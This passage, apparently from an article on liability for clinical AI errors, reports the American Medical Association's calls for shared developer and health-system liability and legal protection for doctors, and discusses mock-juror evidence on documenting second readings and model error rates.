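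The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, wants to shift some of this risk. It thinks developers and health systems should answer for the parts of the process they control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). While these remain proposals, a hospital can record second readings and keep the model's measured error rates available, since both influenced mock jurors. None of these experiments compared doctors who had documented a known fault in the model with doctors who had not, so it is unclear whether documenting a confirmed shortcut would help in court.
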